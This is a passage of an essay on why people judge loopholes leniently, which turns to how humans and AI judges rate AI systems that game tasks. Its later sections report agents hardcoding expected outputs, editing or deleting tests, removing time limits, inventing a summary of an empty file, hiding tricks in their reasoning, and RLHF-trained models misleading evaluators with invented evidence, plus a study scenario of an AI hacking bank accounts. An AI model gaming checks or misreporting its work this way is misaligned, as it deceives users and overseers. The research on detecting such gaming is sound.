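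Neither omissions nor side effects are very close to loopholes, since there is no instruction whose wording the person satisfies. Side effects can't explain why Omar is treated leniently, because he doesn't bounce the ball in order to annoy his housemate, so the noise is a side effect whether he uses the loophole or refuses. But both omissions and side effects show that people care about how someone brought about a harm, even when that person could foresee it. DeScioli and colleagues also cite several studies in which people judged lying by omission to be less wrong than telling a lie, so this extends to deception.

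### Victims, bystanders and people with something to gain

All the participants in DeScioli's experiments were bystanders, and so were most of the people who rated loopholes. When adults predicted how angry Omar's housemate would be, they were guessing how a victim would feel. If victims care mainly about the result, as they seem to with paltering, bystanders may underestimate the victim's anger.

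The evidence that victims and third parties judge differently is patchy. Both were lenient when the harm was delegated, so being harmed doesn't make people ignore how the harm came about. The tax studies have no individual victim, but the tax officers in Kirchler's study come nearest, since their job is to collect the money. They rated avoidance, flight and evasion all as less fair than the other groups did, but they still considered avoidance the fairest of the three.

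People who could gain from avoiding or evading tax sometimes judge it more leniently. Small business owners, the only group in the survey who could have moved a business abroad, thought tax flight was fairer than the other groups did. Among business lawyers, those who knew more about tax also thought avoidance was fairer (a correlation of 0.56), perhaps because knowing the rules makes it easier to see avoidance as skill, or because advising on it is part of their work. Kołodziej expected employees and entrepreneurs to favour their own group, but found this only when entrepreneurs judged other entrepreneurs' legal avoidance. She also cites a laboratory experiment in which people who could evade tax considered evasion less unethical than people who couldn't.

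None of these studies lets a victim and a bystander punish the same loophole at their own expense. A simple experiment could do this. One player would ask another to leave some of the money in a shared pot, and the second could comply, refuse, or exploit the loophole by leaving a single coin. The player who asked and an uninvolved third player could then each pay to reduce the second player's earnings. If the player who asked punished the single coin as heavily as a refusal but the third player didn't, that would suggest that the leniency in the questionnaires is mostly limited to people who have lost nothing.

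## Why loopholes are judged less harshly, and whether they should be

Psychologists have measured the leniency towards loopholes more carefully than they have explained it. There are at least six possible explanations, and the experiments so far weren't designed to choose between them. The explanations imply that leniency should shrink under different conditions, which the example of Omar's basketball illustrates.

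| Explanation | Why people go easier on the loophole | When leniency should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about intent | Omar may have misunderstood | Omar admits that he understood |
| Respect | By obeying the words, Omar accepts that his housemate can tell him what to do | Omar obeys mockingly |
| Shared fault | His housemate should have worded the request better | She had no time to choose her words |
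| Cleverness and humor | The trick is fun | The trick is dull, or everyone has seen it before |
| No formal violation | Omar did nothing that the request forbade | People read "kitchen" as covering the whole house |
| Less harm | A ball in the living room is less of a nuisance | The ball is just as loud there |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A complete account has to explain why people are fairly lenient towards Omar but much less lenient towards Finn, who put one stolen package back and took another.

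### Doubt about intent

Parece and colleagues reject the explanation that people go easier on Omar because they think he may have misunderstood. First, a claim of genuine confusion in their stories wouldn't pass "the giggle test". Second, the explanation becomes circular when it is applied to the moral stories. On this explanation, people stop being lenient there because the actor can no longer plausibly deny understanding the request, but that leaves open why Finn can't deny it when Omar can. The natural answer is that nobody would misunderstand a moral request, which amounts to saying that morality is special because it is special. They find the same circularity in the idea that there are some things you don't joke about.

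They are right about that answer, but there may be a better one. A moral request may leave less room for doubt because its purpose is common knowledge. Everyone knows what is wrong with the theft Finn's friend objects to, but only Omar's housemate knows whether she cares about the noise, the plates or the floor. This explanation also applies to neutral requests, so it isn't circular. If the housemate says "no bouncing balls in the kitchen, I'm on the phone", her purpose is as plain as the friend's. Parece and colleagues didn't ask participants how likely the actor was to have misunderstood. Asking would show whether Omar gets more benefit of the doubt than Finn. If both get almost none, the giggle test still rules out this explanation.

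Deniability might also protect speakers when everyone knows what they meant. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* describes a faculty meeting where Lucy glares at her rival Michael and says she knows nobody would ever dream of breaching confidentiality. Everyone understands that she is accusing him. But many groups have an unwritten rule that people may be as hostile as they like through hints, as long as nobody discusses the hints openly. Michael would break that rule by saying he was hurt, so Lucy is safe even though she has fooled no one. Courts have a formal version of this protection. In one case, a witness named Bronston was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. He had had one himself, but the Supreme Court ruled in his case in 1973 that misleading a court with a true statement isn't perjury.

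Leo Katz, a legal theorist, gives a political example in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the Solidarity trade union by strolling along the main promenade with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast. The government knew what they meant, but to stop them it would have had to punish people for how they wore their hats.

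Berstler's theory concerns what people say, but it extends fairly easily to loopholes, which are things people do. Omar's housemate may know exactly what he is up to and still find it awkward to treat him as defiant when he has officially obeyed. This explanation is plausible, but like the idea that a speaker is too embarrassed to punish, it doesn't explain why participants also expected speakers to be less upset. And at home, the housemate can simply say "you know what I meant", as people often do. A rule against saying so is more believable in an office or a courtroom.

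### Credit for keeping to the words

The unwritten rule that protects Lucy also limits conflict. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), Berstler compares such exchanges to the proxy battles of the Cold War, in which each side shows that it will go only so far. A loophole might reassure a speaker in the same way. Omar's housemate may mind a loophole less than an open refusal because only the refusal challenges her right to tell him what to do in their kitchen.

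But people can also obey words in order to insult the person who spoke them. Katz writes that in 1988 some East German high school students protested against militarism by pinning a poem from the official army newspaper to the school bulletin board. The poem was an embarrassingly bad love song to a Kalashnikov, and the students added a caption saying how deeply it had impressed them. Nobody would call this respect for the army. So keeping to the words should earn credit only when the obedience looks at least partly sincere, and Finn's doesn't. This condition would explain why people treat moral loopholes more harshly.

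People may judge loopholes less harshly because the speaker is partly at fault for leaving a gap. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia held a strong version of this view about statutes. In a 2014 dissent quoted in *Workarounds in Law* (Samaha, 2025), he wrote that courts shouldn't plug loopholes, that it is "the role of good lawyers to identify and exploit them", and that Congress can eliminate them if it wants to. A legislature has time and expert drafters, so this explanation predicts more leniency about laws than about something a housemate says while a ball is bouncing past the plates. It also predicts that bystanders will be more lenient than speakers, who would have to accept some of the blame themselves.

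But "put that package back" is no more careless than "no bouncing balls in the kitchen", and Finn got much less leniency. A defender could reply that Finn's duty didn't come from his friend's words, so the wording can't excuse him. That's a good reply, but it limits the shared-fault explanation to duties the speaker created.

The lack of a formal violation is the explanation with the best experimental support, because people judge the same act to be worse when they learn it is illegal. But it can't explain why leniency shrinks in the moral stories. Finn did what his friend literally said just as fully as Omar did, so if this were the only reason for leniency, he should get as much credit.

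### Clever thefts

Cleverness is a better reason for leniency on this point, because people's admiration for a trick seems to depend on how much damage it does. In *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion* (Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino, 2017), 247 law students, most of whom had practised or taught law, each read one of two stories about a cashier who steals $50. In one, the cashier takes the money from the register. In the other, the cashier processes a fake return first. The students rated the second theft slightly less unethical (6.42 against 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 7) and recommended a milder punishment (5.01 against 5.65). They rated its creativity at only 3.27 out of 7, so a small amount of ingenuity apparently reduced the recommended punishment by about 14%, measured from the bottom of the scale.

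According to Many Co-Authors, Gino ran that study, and Wiltermuth says he has never had the raw data. The evidence about damage doesn't depend on that study. Wiltermuth collected the data for the second study, in which 419 people read about malware that arrives in a fake traffic ticket. The malware was either ordinary or highly ingenious, and it either sent victims' data to advertisers or did the victims significant harm. Across their studies, Wiltermuth and colleagues found that creativity softened people's judgments mainly when an act seemed to do little harm.

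Loopholes show the same pattern, since amusement and leniency both fell in the moral stories. This explanation avoids the circularity that Parece and colleagues criticize, because harm stops people from admiring a trick whatever its moral category. But none of the creative wrongs was a loophole; the fake return broke the law as plainly as the other theft. The results therefore show that cleverness can produce leniency, but not how much of Omar's leniency comes from it.

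### Less harm

Parece and colleagues suspect that harm explains why the gap between judgments of loopholes and open refusal is narrower in moral stories. They observe that a loophole denies the speaker what they wanted in both kinds of story, and causes harm only in the moral ones. But open refusal also causes harm in the moral stories, so the presence of harm alone can't explain the narrower gap.

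The gap could narrow when refusal does little more harm than the loophole. Omar's loophole spares the plates, but Finn's neighbour loses a package whether Finn uses the loophole or refuses. Harm therefore predicts a gap for Omar and none for Finn, which is close to what the ratings show. It doesn't explain why two thirds of choices in the moral stories still went against refusal. A little credit for obeying the words would explain that, so a reasonable guess is that the leniency is mostly about harm, with formalism and amusement adding a little.

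Researchers could check this fairly easily with the existing 24 stories by asking new participants how much damage each ending does and how far it gives the speaker what they wanted. They could then test whether people are most lenient in the stories whose endings differ most on these ratings. If the relation is strong, and is the same for moral and neutral stories, there may be no special effect of morality left to explain.

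### When is a penalty too small?

None of these explanations shows whether people are too lenient, which depends on the standard for the right penalty.

One standard for a penalty is whether it deters people. Qian and colleagues (2024) model a person who uses a loophole as weighing what they want against the social penalty for getting it. Complying brings no penalty but gives up the goal. Refusing achieves the goal but brings the full penalty, while a loophole achieves most of the goal with a smaller penalty. If that's right, a household or state that punishes loopholes even more lightly relative to refusal should expect more of them.

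Loopholes and refusals still need not be punished equally. Suppose that Omar gains 10 units of satisfaction from bouncing his ball in the kitchen, that his housemate always notices, and that he cares only about that satisfaction and any penalty. A penalty just above 10 will stop him. If using the loophole and bouncing it in the living room is worth only 8 to him, a penalty just above 8 is enough, so punishing the loophole a fifth less is justified. Participants expected roughly that reduction. But loopholes are often harder to notice. If his housemate catches the living-room bouncing only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 16 to stop him, because he receives it half as often. By this standard, people who punish a hidden loophole less than an open refusal should instead punish it more than the refusal.

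Other standards lead to different answers. If penalties should match harm, Omar deserves his lighter penalty but Finn doesn't. If they should match the actor's state of mind, neither does, since both knew what the speaker wanted. One could even argue for punishing them more, because finding a loophole takes more thought than ignoring somebody, and Wiltermuth and colleagues point out that legal systems generally punish planned crimes more severely than impulsive ones. Wiltermuth and colleagues also worry that people may stop regarding a system as fair if it treats similar wrongs differently.

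Deterrence is probably the most useful standard when the same situation will come up many times, and fault is a more natural standard for a single betrayal.

### For and against going easy

The best reasons for leniency concern written rules with official penalties. One is that people should have fair notice of what can be punished. A driver who looks up the parking law and finds that a valid plate is enough has done what we normally ask of citizens. If an officer can fine him anyway for defeating the law's purpose, he has to guess what the purpose was and how the officer will see it. Businesses and families also plan around rules, which they can't do if the rules extend to whatever somebody later decides they were for.

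Another worry is that officials with the power to punish violations of a rule's spirit can use it against unpopular people. Flanagan and colleagues found that people are readier to say somebody broke a rule when they already think badly of that person. Samaha also cites an argument that judges who stick to the text push legislators to draft more carefully, although he notes doubts about whether courts can have that effect.

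These reasons support not fining the driver, but people can still blame him for taking a space he didn't need. They hardly apply to Omar, who knew what his housemate wanted, was never going to be fined, and could have asked if he had been unsure.

However, exploiting a loophole means deliberately defeating a purpose, which is usually what makes an act blameworthy. Many people who do it also deceive others by acting as though they have cooperated. People don't seem to judge them much more harshly for this. The cashier who faked a return forged a record as well as stealing, yet the law students recommended a milder punishment.

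Leniency also gives people a reason to look for loopholes. Unlike a refusal to comply, which is over once it has happened, a loophole stays open to anyone who hears about it, and closing it usually means a longer rule for everybody. Wiltermuth and colleagues found that people were more willing to copy creative wrongdoing when it seemed to do little harm, which is also when they judged it most leniently. These small harms add up, as in their example of smog inspectors who pass cars that should fail. One extra car makes little difference, but together the cars cause dirtier air and more disease.

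### Katz's argument that loopholes are nobody's mistake

Both sides of this argument assume that loopholes appear where a rule's wording fails to match its purpose. Katz calls this the mismatch theory and thinks it is almost surely wrong. If it were right, he doesn't see why people could evade the orders of a dictator, who isn't bound by the rule of law. He also points to religion, saying that Jesuits advised a man who was forbidden to duel to let his opponent know where and when he would be strolling. If the opponent turned up ready to fight, the man would only be defending himself. Believers who may not charge interest buy an object from the borrower, who agrees to buy it back later for more. Under the mismatch theory, these people would be taking advantage of God's careless drafting, and they clearly don't see it that way. Katz adds that he feels better misleading people than lying to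 them, although no legislature wrote the rule against deception.

His own theory, in the follow-up post *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, comes from the mathematics of voting. Suppose a legislature has three groups of equal size, and each ranks a bill, an amended version of it, and no change:

- Group 1: amended bill, then bill, then no change.
- Group 2: bill, then no change, then amended bill.
- Group 3: no change, then amended bill, then bill.

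Groups 1 and 2 prefer the bill to no change, so it would pass without an amendment. But groups 1 and 3 prefer the amended version, so the amendment passes first. Groups 2 and 3 then prefer no change to the amended bill, so it fails. Without breaking any rule, group 3 has defeated a bill that most members wanted by adding an option that most members dislike.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet a few modest conditions unless it copies one voter's ranking. Katz applies this to law by replacing the voters with criteria. Nearly every law has to balance several aims, so someone can manipulate it by adding or removing an option. He concludes that loopholes are logically unavoidable, and that lawyers need not feel worse about using them than politicians do about killer amendments.

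The rival view is that a loophole is a gap between a rule and its justification. Ferzan (2012), in *Why the Law Is So Perverse*, a review of Katz's book of the same name, tests both views on the case of a woman who wants to kill an attacker and get away with it. The law prefers that she retreat if she safely can, and lets her kill in self-defense if she can't, so she cuts off her own retreat. Katz argues that removing this option changes how the law ranks the remaining two. Ferzan explains the case with the single principle that an innocent defender may kill only when it is necessary. Because the woman found a way to kill when it wasn't necessary, she evaded the reason for the rule. Ferzan argues that this gap between the rule and its justification explains the case better than voting theory does.

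In another of Katz's examples, a tourist from a brutal dictatorship wants to stay in the US but doesn't qualify for asylum, because nobody is persecuting him. His lawyer suggests that he speak out against his government now, so that he can't safely go home. By doing so he removes his own safe option, as the woman did. Yet most people would presumably judge them very differently. The rival view can explain this, because he then really needs protection, which is what asylum is for, while she never needed to kill. Katz's theory treats the two cases as having the same structure, so it gives no reason to excuse only one of them.

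Religious devices remain a good objection to the rival view, since it's hard to say what purpose a divine command has beyond the command itself. But believers who think that God accepts the device aren't knowingly defeating his purpose, so they would count as complying and would resemble tax avoiders only superficially. Omar's case can be explained without voting theory, because his housemate has a clear purpose that her words don't quite cover.

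Huang (2013), in *Leo Katz, Why the Law is So Perverse*, is broadly sympathetic to the book but notes that it never explains exactly how Arrow's theorem connects to loopholes. Another response, *Why Is Law Perverse?*, asks why law hasn't become more coherent, given that people in most areas of life learn to reduce this sort of inconsistency. It tentatively suggests that lawmakers feel little pressure to improve because most people can't choose which laws they live under. If so, logic may make some loopholes unavoidable, but not as many as there are.

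Katz's moral conclusion is the weakest part of his argument. He compares a lawyer who uses a loophole to a chess player who makes a strategic sacrifice. But a sacrifice doesn't defeat any purpose the players share, and both agreed to play that way. Lawmakers can't close every loophole, but that doesn't excuse exploiting them, just as we blame burglars even though no house can be made impossible to burgle. His argument does have some force when a law's aims conflict so badly that it has no settled purpose to defeat, as may be true of parts of a tax code.

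### When getting round a rule seems right

People sometimes think somebody was right to get round a law even when its purpose is clear. Samaha, following earlier authors, defines legal workarounds as acts that appear consistent with the formal law but inconsistent with its purposes or with what people expected of it. One proposal, for example, was to mint a trillion-dollar coin so the US government could keep paying its bills despite the legal limit on its debt. Many workarounds are loopholes by this definition, but "workaround" sounds much kinder than "loophole".

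Samaha borrows the idea of a workaround from software. When a program has a bug, the best solution is a patch from its designers. If no patch arrives, users may combine existing features to get the job done. They haven't breached any security, and usually nobody minds. Laws have bugs too, and legislatures can take decades to patch them. A legal workaround looks most defensible when the rule no longer serves a legitimate purpose, or when officials are using it against its original purpose.

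Samaha also doubts that lawmakers always want people to obey the spirit of a law. They know they can't foresee everything, and some would be glad for later generations to find a way round an outdated procedure. Those who don't want this can draft laws to prevent it. The US Constitution applies the procedure for bills to every other order, resolution or vote that needs both houses, so members of Congress can't avoid it by calling a bill something else. A law can also state the result it requires and leave the method open. When lawmakers do neither, he suggests, they may not have been strongly opposed to workarounds. But they may also just not have thought of them, which is probably why Omar's housemate didn't mention the living room.

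Even justified workarounds reduce the pressure to replace a bad rule, because they let people live with it. So Samaha wouldn't endorse workarounds in general, and would weigh their benefits against their side effects and the effort they take.

His reasons for tolerance depend heavily on how hard it is to change the rule or consult the people who made it. Many of the lawmakers behind an old statute are dead, and amending it may be close to impossible. But Omar's housemate is standing in the kitchen, so if he thinks her request is unreasonable, he can tell her, and she can explain, change or withdraw it in a few seconds.

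## How people judge and grade AI systems that game a task

People who judge Omar can assume that he understood his housemate and could have gone outside. When an AI system games a task, they can't be as sure that it understood the instruction or could have acted differently. They can also blame other people, such as the user who gave the instruction and the company that built the system. Rating an AI system is a narrower job than assigning blame, because the rater only has to notice that a response games the task and decide how much to lower its score. Researchers have studied blame and noticing in some detail, but they have barely studied how much raters lower the score.

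### An AI system that hacks bank accounts

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to generate money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. This satisfies the words of the request at a stranger's expense. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved from 0 to 100, and on average gave the AI system 78 and the user 45.

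The researchers then varied the story, and roughly 50 to 85 people read each version. In some versions, the instruction was explicitly to hack the accounts. In others, an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 26 | 94 |
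| Make money by hacking | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Human | 57 | 87 |

People blame an AI system less than a person for the same act. An AI system that chose to hack got 20 points less blame than a human who made the same choice, and one that followed orders got 40 points less. But when nobody had asked for anything illegal, the AI system still got far more blame than its user.

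When people blame a machine less, they may blame the person who gave it the task more. A human who innocently asked for money got 50 points when an AI system did the hacking, while an AI system that made the same request of a human got 26. The two parties' scores add up to 124 in one story and 120 in the other, although participants rated each party separately and the totals did not have to match. The similarity might be a coincidence, since the totals for the other pair of stories are further apart (134 and 144).

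In another version, the system's developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants thought the developer contributed about as much to the losses as the AI system did. Mentioning the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI system. Carro and Lagnado also described the system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user then fell from 50 to 28, and participants blamed the tool more than the model that directed it (79 against 70). A company could therefore affect how much people blame its customers just by changing how it describes its product.

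Participants blamed the system about as much when it decided by itself to get money to gain influence in society (an average of 73) as when it was only pursuing the user's goal (74). Perhaps they thought theft was already bad enough, or didn't take the idea of a machine seeking power very seriously.

In all of these stories, somebody hacks the banks. No version has the AI system refuse, or report that it can't find an honest way to make money, so the experiments don't measure leniency. Such a version could easily reverse the usual ranking, because Finn's refusal leaves his neighbour without a package, while an AI system that declined to make money would hurt nobody. People who think Finn's loophole is slightly better than his refusal might well think hacking the banks is far worse than refusing.

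### When people can see the engineers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train. Four miners on board will die unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
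|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much as they judged the repairman unless the story mentioned the robot's engineers, in which case they judged the robot more strictly for exactly the same action. Mentioning the engineers lowered permissibility ratings by 9 points, which is statistically significant, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The comparisons with the repairman are less certain, and they weren't significant for the question of what should happen.

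Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Neither reason applies easily to gaming, because nobody programs a language model to invent a summary of a missing article the way engineers might program a robot to divert a train. The story also left open whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and Chen and Xie think people might judge explicit rules more strictly. If so, people might judge a developer less harshly if the system learned a trick during training than if the developer wrote the trick into the code. Participants judged permissibility, not blame, and the story involved no gaming, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people would react to it.

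### Do people blame machines less?

*How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) compared moral wrongs that people had reported encountering from real AI systems with nearly identical stories about human wrongdoers. Participants judged the humans' behaviour to be more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. They tended to say that the AI systems were programmed and so hadn't meant to do what they did. They described the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an innocent mistake.

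In a second study, Wilson and colleagues also showed participants the matching story with the other kind of wrongdoer, but this didn't significantly change the ratings. People seem to endorse judging the two wrongdoers differently even when they see both stories, so the difference is less likely to result from inattention.

Other research is more mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, and one in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. Chen and Xie cite work on dilemmas like the mine train in which people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing. Overall, people usually seem to blame a machine less than a human for actively doing something wrong, and to hold its user or developer partly responsible.

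The belief that a machine didn't game the task on purpose is similar to the doubt about intent that might help Omar. This belief fits recent models less well than older ones.

Raters who blame a system less won't necessarily give it a higher score. They can give an invented summary the lowest mark without blaming the model that wrote it. But opinions about fault could still affect the score. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, made up a summary after finding a file that someone had left empty. A rater who mostly blames that person may feel that marking the model down is unfair.

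### Missing it and excusing it

When an AI invents a summary of an empty file, raters can give the summary a good score for two reasons. They may not know the file was empty, and so miss the gaming. Or they may know but excuse it because they prefer a readable summary to a message saying there was nothing to summarise.

Scores alone don't show whether a rater missed the gaming or noticed it and excused it. Either failure could reward gaming in training, but they need different remedies. More time, better tools or access to the original file would help a rater who missed the gaming. A rater who excused it needs clearer instructions about what to penalise instead.

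Studying the gaming that raters miss takes different experiments from studying the gaming they excuse. The first requires tasks whose right answers the researchers already know. For the second, researchers have to make sure that the raters know about the gaming, then compare the score it gets with the score an honest failure gets. Nearly all of the research is on gaming that raters miss.

### Errors after training on human feedback

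The best-known evidence on whether people notice when a model games a task comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with rewards that imitated human evaluators, then hired people to check the models' work from before and after the training. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators read the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

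| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, from judgments of the same kind of task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, from the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly any more correct. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after the first kind of training, up from 41.0%. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

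The evaluators' comments help explain this. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and they passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write but failed more difficult ones. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, so Wen and colleagues had designed the reward to imitate such quick checks.

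These were failures to notice, since Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and gave them no reason to be lenient. The models were much weaker than today's. Stronger models are right more often but are probably also more persuasive when they're wrong, so the error rates could rise or fall. Three minutes is also little time to check a passage of several thousand words.

Raters who can't tell what happened may be too harsh instead of too generous. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a test in which ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions with AI systems and judged from the text alone whether a system had complied with its instructions, complied partly, or only appeared to comply. The volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement). A majority failed to recognise any of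 the 15 genuinely compliant responses. The author meant the task to be very difficult, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary rating, but it does show that raters who fail to detect gaming can also doubt honest systems.

### What written guidelines can do

Raters do much better when they can see the evidence and know what to look for. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a coding agent to solve programming problems. In many, the agent took a shortcut, such as writing the expected outputs directly into its program or editing the tests so that they checked less. A language model labelled most of the attempts. To check its labels, the researchers gave 305 attempts to an outside annotator who couldn't see the labels. The annotator followed written guidelines, used a language model to help interpret the code, and in 97.0% of cases agreed with the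 label on whether the agent had taken a shortcut.

This result is much better than that of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, but the tasks were different. Anyone who looks at the file can see that a test was deleted, while a subtly wrong argument about a long passage may take an hour to refute. The 97% also comes from only one person, and it doesn't estimate agreement across the whole collection because Jiang and colleagues chose the sample to cover every type of case.

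The annotator and the model that supplied the labels agreed on 296 of 305 cases and disagreed on nine. In five of the nine, the agent had changed the expected outputs in the test file or made the file invalid, and the annotator didn't count this as a shortcut. In two more, the model's label was wrong, because the agent's program always printed the same answer and that answer happened to be correct for every input. The last two were borderline. The annotator was therefore milder than the model in at least seven of the nine cases, and in the first five may have been excusing something visible. Five cases is a small number, but a study of leniency should look at cases like these.

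Jiang and colleagues also labelled failed attempts as shortcut behaviour. For example, an agent might delete one test but gain nothing because it still fails another. Counting only successful shortcuts would excuse agents that tried to cheat and failed, much as people blame a failed attempt at harm less than a successful one.

### Disputed cases

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it gamed the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left the test files in the same folder, where the agents could read or edit them. Nine of the problems had tests that either rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules.

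Gabor and colleagues say it could reasonably count as harmless or even desirable for an agent to repair a faulty test so that it accepts every correct answer. This is the reverse of a loophole, like wearing clean new shoes in John's house, because it breaks the rule against touching the tests but serves their purpose. Google's agent sometimes deleted the test file after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues classed this as bad behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it gained the agent nothing. They did count it as reward hacking when the same agent removed the test script's time limit, even though the program it then submitted was correct.

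The most consequential dispute is over whether programs that work on many inputs but not all count as hacking. An agent might solve small cases properly and print 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. This could be an honest best effort or a way to collect points. Gabor and colleagues put such programs in a separate category, which covered 20.7% of the submissions by Anthropic's Claude Code on the sound problems, compared with 2.1% for writing test answers into the program. In a related test judged by GPT-5, the model behind Claude Code had a hacking rate of 4.5%, or 25.3% if these partial solutions were counted.

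The flawed problems were also the hardest to grade. On the sound ones, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On the nine flawed ones, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. One of those false alarms was a program that calculated the right number and then printed it with the exact number of decimal places that the tests arbitrarily demanded, which the human reviewers didn't consider hacking. Both missed hacks involved a problem with an incorrect test, which GPT-5 couldn't see. The 12 confirmed cases are too few to rank one judge above another, but they suggest that the difficult cases are the ones with bad instructions.

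Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, took 491 programs they had already confirmed as hacks and had judges decide whether the reasoning the model wrote beforehand admitted the trick, hid it, or presented it as legitimate. A human annotator judged that the reasoning hid or disguised the trick in 24.0% of a random sample of 150. Three language models gave figures of 30.1%, 34.8% and 35.4% for the full set. Given the sample size, the human's figure for the full set could have been anywhere from about 18% to 31%, so it would probably still have been lower than those of the two stricter models.

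The judges weren't rating how bad the hacks were, so the results don't show that people are more lenient toward gaming than models are. A model can describe its trick openly and still cheat. Since everyone involved was looking at known hacks, Hu and colleagues could also have studied whether judges excuse them, just by asking what score each program deserved.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

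A developer may need millions of judgments, and human raters are slow and expensive, so language models increasingly do the rating. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 5,021 responses from six existing collections. Each model read a task and a response, then estimated the probability that the response was reward hacking. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, classified 93% of responses correctly. It gave a randomly chosen hack a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean response about 96% of the time. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35.3% of the clean responses.

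Four of the judges did well overall but less well on long sessions in which an AI system used tools over many turns. Their accuracy on these sessions was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other collections, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The long sessions also differed in subject and in the type of hack, so length may not be the reason. Developers increasingly want AI systems to do this kind of work, which is also the hardest for a person to check.

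High accuracy can also be misleading when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 23 with hacks. A judge that wrongly flags 3.5% of clean responses, as Qwen 3.5 Flash did, would flag about 34 of the honest runs, so a developer who penalised every flagged response would punish more honest work than gaming.

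Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, got worse results with harder material. They had a language model write 517 realistic conversations between programmers and coding assistants, about half of them containing a hack, and had software engineers check them. On a measure that counts both missed hacks and false alarms, GPT-5.2, the best judge available in January 2026, scored 45% when given one conversation at a time and 63% when given conversations in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single conversations but missed a great many hacks.

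Judges also did better when most of the conversations in a group were honest. If nearly all of them are gamed, a judge may mistake gaming for the normal way to do the task. This could be a problem for pairwise comparisons, because the two responses often come from the same model and may use the same trick.

Newer models will probably do better than these, but a good score on one set of cases may not carry over to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Asking several models doesn't help much either. The three best judges in Deshpande and colleagues' study gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, so they presumably shared many of their mistakes.

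### Judges that notice and excuse

Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of each judge's explanations, and some of the failures they found look like excuses. In several conversations, the user accepted the work without realising that the assistant had cheated, and the judges frequently called these conversations harmless because "the user explicitly accepted this". They were also too forgiving when an assistant admitted what it had done, such as writing inefficient code. They dismissed some poor solutions as engineering shortcomings, even after the researchers gave them a more pointed definition of reward hacking.

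These excuses have some merit. If a user knows about a shortcut and is happy with it, the assistant hasn't defeated the user's purpose. But a user who accepts the work because he hasn't noticed the shortcut hasn't agreed to it. An assistant that says what it left undone also deserves some credit for openness, since this is closer to open refusal than to exploiting a loophole, but it shouldn't get credit for finishing the task. Deshpande and colleagues don't report how often each excuse appeared, and a judge's stated reason may have had little to do with its verdict. Their findings are suggestive evidence that AI judges excuse loopholes, and there seems to be no comparable evidence about human judges.

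Hu and colleagues found something similar when they asked a small coding model about its own conduct. In multiple-choice questions, the model correctly identified three testing tricks as reward hacks. But when asked about tricks it was considering using itself, it sometimes answered that they were ways to *prevent* reward hacking. It did this more often after training that had rewarded the tricks while the instructions condemned them. This is probably a concern for developers who use a model to grade its own work or that of a closely related model.

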